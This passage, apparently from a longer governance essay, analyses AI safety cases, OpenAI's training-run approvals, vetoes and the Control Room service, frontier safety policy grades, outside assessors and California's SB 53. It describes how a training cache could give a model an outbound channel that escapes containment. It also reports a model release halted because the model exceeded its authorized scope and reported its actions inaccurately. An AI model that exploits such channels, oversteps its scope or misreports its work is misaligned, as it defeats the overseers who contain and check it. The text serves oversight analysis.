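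For AI models, the argument usually takes one of three forms, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the capabilities it would need to do the harm.
- **Control:** the model may have them, but the developer's safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

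A security design review mostly concerns control. Suppose a developer argues that a model in training can't attack anyone because the training cluster has no live internet access, but the model can read saved copies of web pages from a cache. A design reviewer would ask what the cache does when the model requests a page it hasn't saved. If the cache fetches the page from the internet, the model can send messages out through its choice of addresses, and the main claim of the safety case is false. OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem in mind when it recommended attacking every service that a model could touch during training. Its example was an internet cache, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

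The argument depends more on such details as models become more capable. A developer can rely on a model's inability to do something only until the model learns to do it, and alignment is hard to demonstrate while training is still changing how the model behaves. OpenAI writes that, for this reason, it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training.

### Who can stop a training run

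The fullest account of OpenAI's new review process comes from a journalist at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. It has four main steps:

1. The senior leader in charge of the training run takes direct responsibility for the safety case, which has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
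3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors must get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them, and expects to revise them.

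The dissent report most resembles an independent design review. Someone from another team writes it, which should satisfy NIST's condition of independence if that person took no part in the design. Making dissent compulsory also makes criticizing colleagues somewhat less awkward, but everyone may come to treat the report as a ritual. A company could check for this by counting how many dissent reports led to a change in a run, which is the banking regulators' old test of influence.

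The veto holders are better described as several approvers who must all agree than as independent reviewers, since at least one of them leads research and presumably wants the run to go ahead. Any one of them can stop a training run. This is stricter than the process for releases, where the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend that OpenAI's leadership hold a model back.

To estimate how much a second or third veto adds, suppose that each of three leaders would fail to stop 40% of dangerous runs and would wrongly stop 5% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

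| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs that somebody stops |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 40% | 5% |
| Two of three leaders together | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three leaders | 6.4% | 14% |

Individual vetoes stop about one safe run in seven, and they may be less effective against dangerous runs than they look here, because all three leaders read the same safety case. Suppose that in a quarter of dangerous runs the documents leave out the fact that makes the run dangerous, so no leader can notice it. Each leader still misses 40% overall, because each misses 20% of the remaining dangers. All three would let 25.6% of dangerous runs go ahead (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³), four times the rate in the table. Adding a fourth veto would hardly help. A dissent report that brings in a missing fact would help much more, and so would a design reviewer who had seen the cluster as well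 as the documents.

### From training to release

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and not internal or external deployment. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described a broader process that divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment. Before a model advances to the next stage, it needs a safety review of whether the protections together are sufficient for what it can do and what it can reach.

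The middle stage, internal use, deserves its own approval because a model that employees use every day can read their files and run code on the company's machines, even if no customer sees it. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

OpenAI is less definite about who checks these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. A company that wanted to ensure these checks happen would list the decisions that must go to each body, such as the first internal use of any more capable model.

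Approval also needs technical enforcement. In the invented case, the rules required an administrator to have a signed form before each export, but the system would have allowed an export of the weights without one. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for research called Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. Control Room gives the job an identification number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the system running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room refuses the job all further output within 35 seconds. Every job also stops if Control Room itself fails.

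Work stops unless there is a valid approval, which reverses the usual default. OpenAI put the check where models produce output because research code changes too often to hold a critical safety measure. The service can't detect a bad safety case, so a job with a valid approval will run even if the argument behind it is bad.

OpenAI applied the same default to alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't need to prove first that the model did something wrong, which is sensible when an attack can be over in an hour.

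### How companies' published rules compare

Many AI companies have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how they will keep the risks of their most capable models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' policies in December 2025. They based their 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

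They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the policy | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. This seems right, since appointing somebody to challenge a release doesn't require new science.

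Two criteria directly concern internal challenge. The first is whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because it documented a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies evidently scored 0%. The second criterion is internal audit, on which seven of the twelve companies scored 0%.

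Most companies' policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A reviewer at such a company could report a serious risk and no one would be able to say whether it was too high for release.

A company with a low score may still make good decisions. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had committed to on paper, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. A company with careful reviewers but a short policy would therefore score poorly. Scoring also involved judgment. The grades describe the policies as they stood in 2025, before OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and its rules for safety cases. Revised policies aren't always better,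 though, as Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

Companies tend to disclose more about how they test models than about who approves a release. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated safety evaluations with red-teaming by specialist teams, and documents separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities for its Gemini models. These tests and documents give an approver evidence, but they don't establish who the approver is or whether the people who ran the tests could stop the release.

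### Two decisions in 2026

Two decisions OpenAI made in 2026, the first about research and the second about a public release, show how much a company usually reveals about an approval.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from producing output in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It was concerned that the environments might not contain the models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It improved the isolation of untrusted code, restricted network connections, reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs always hold) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and put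 its largest planned run on hold. In mid-August, many jobs were still waiting for their environments to meet the new standard.

This is the nearest public example of a design review that could block work. A job stayed off until the team behind it showed that its environment met a security standard. According to Business Today, Glaese said researchers would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Much of the delay came from raising the standard after the systems already existed. If OpenAI had checked in the spring what its test machines could reach, it would have had fewer to rebuild in August.

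The public record describes the new controls and the pause, but outsiders can't use it to trace any single approval. For instance, they can't see who assessed a particular job, what that person found or whether anyone asked for an exception.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized, and about how accurately it reported what it had done. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

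The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from scientists on September 29. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted "a way to determine how these decisions were made", and independent oversight so that such decisions don't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it odd that anyone would debate whether to release it. He also said the public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

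Barez's request matters because the same outcome could have come about in different ways. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay and the leadership agreed at once, the advisers have influence. If the leadership wanted to go ahead and the board committee stopped it, the board has real power. If everybody worried mainly about the company's reputation two months after the Hugging Face incident was in the news, the advisers' influence and the board's power may not be enough to delay a release next time. The public accounts name only the company as the decision-maker, so an outsider can't tell which of these happened.

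Public decisions also make companies look better than a full record would. A company has reason to publicize holding back a model, but no reason to mention that it overruled its reviewer and released a model without incident. To judge whether a company's reviewers matter, one would need to know how often they objected and what happened each time.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside assessors could fill some of this gap. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement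 learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

The terms give assessors less access than an employee would have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

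Publication rules affect what the public could learn about an approval. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of these rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

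Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a senior leader pressed the author of a dissent report to soften it. No document records this, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo couldn't publish the claim, but it could state that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what. That disclosure is better than silence, and the rule protects the company against gossip. But pressure on reviewers usually happens in conversation, so the rule works least well in the cases where an outside check would be most useful.

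### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of this record compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves large developers to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise. The law also requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and empowers government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

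Under the law, the developer produces two main documents for a deployment decision. One is a framework describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and the other is a transparency report on the model. OpenAI uses its transparency reports to document its risk assessment results and the measures it took in response.

An outsider can therefore compare what a company promised with what it reports, but only if the promise was specific. If a framework requires the head of security to approve every release in writing, a missing signature is a clear breach. But it is hard to imagine a release that would break a rule that a model "may be approved" once the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

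The penalty is also small for a large company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. In the invented case, waiting ten weeks for the approval system would have cost $40 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine. The law probably works mainly through publicity and by giving regulators a text to hold companies to.

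### How little of it concerns security design

Most of these records are about safety in general: what a model can do, how it behaves in tests, and whether the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies seldom publish security design reviews, and the few sentences they do publish describe safeguards in outline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is typical. It states that the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by several people. It also states that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, and that internal and external assessors test its security.

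A reader learns from this description that several people approve, but it would also fit Design B, in which forty people can copy the weights through a program. The outside assessors at OpenAI may not find such a route either, because their first assignments cover alignment, monitoring and how models work, not who can access the weight store.

A company has good reasons to keep the details secret, but it could publish the facts about the review itself at almost no risk. With each release, it could state whether someone outside the design team had reviewed the weight storage and the test environments, whom that person reported to, whether any serious finding was still open on the release date, and who accepted the risk, identified by job title.
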